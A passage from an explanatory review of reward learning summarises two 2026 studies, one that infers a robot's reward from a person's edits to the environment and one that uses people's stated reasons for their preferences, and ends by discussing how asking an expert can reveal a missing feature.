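Other methods change the form of the answer. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. Because the motion is fixed, only the moved objects can explain why it became acceptable. The researchers tested this with a cup next to a laptop, where only the laptop mattered. When they corrected the robot arm's path, none of the models learned that the laptop was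 the reason. When they moved the laptop instead, one model learned a feature close to the true one, while two others learned to avoid too wide an area. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so the test does not show whether other people's edits would be as informative.

A person can also give the reason for a preference. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use the example of someone who always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. The choices alone could reflect a preference for red boxes or for large ones. Their method turns the stated reason into a direction in the network's internal representation of a path, and trains the part of the reward along that direction to explain the choice. When the coincidences in the training data no longer hold in the test environment, the method ranks paths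 correctly up to 1.5 times as often as methods without this step.

The reasons people give can be incomplete too, as the ambiguous instructions in Masked IRL illustrate, and few people could say how much reward they assign to a tunnel as opposed to the pad behind it. But asking the expert is the only one of the four checks that can identify a missing feature by name. If the expert in the leaking building says that the floor is wet, the designer can install a moisture sensor.
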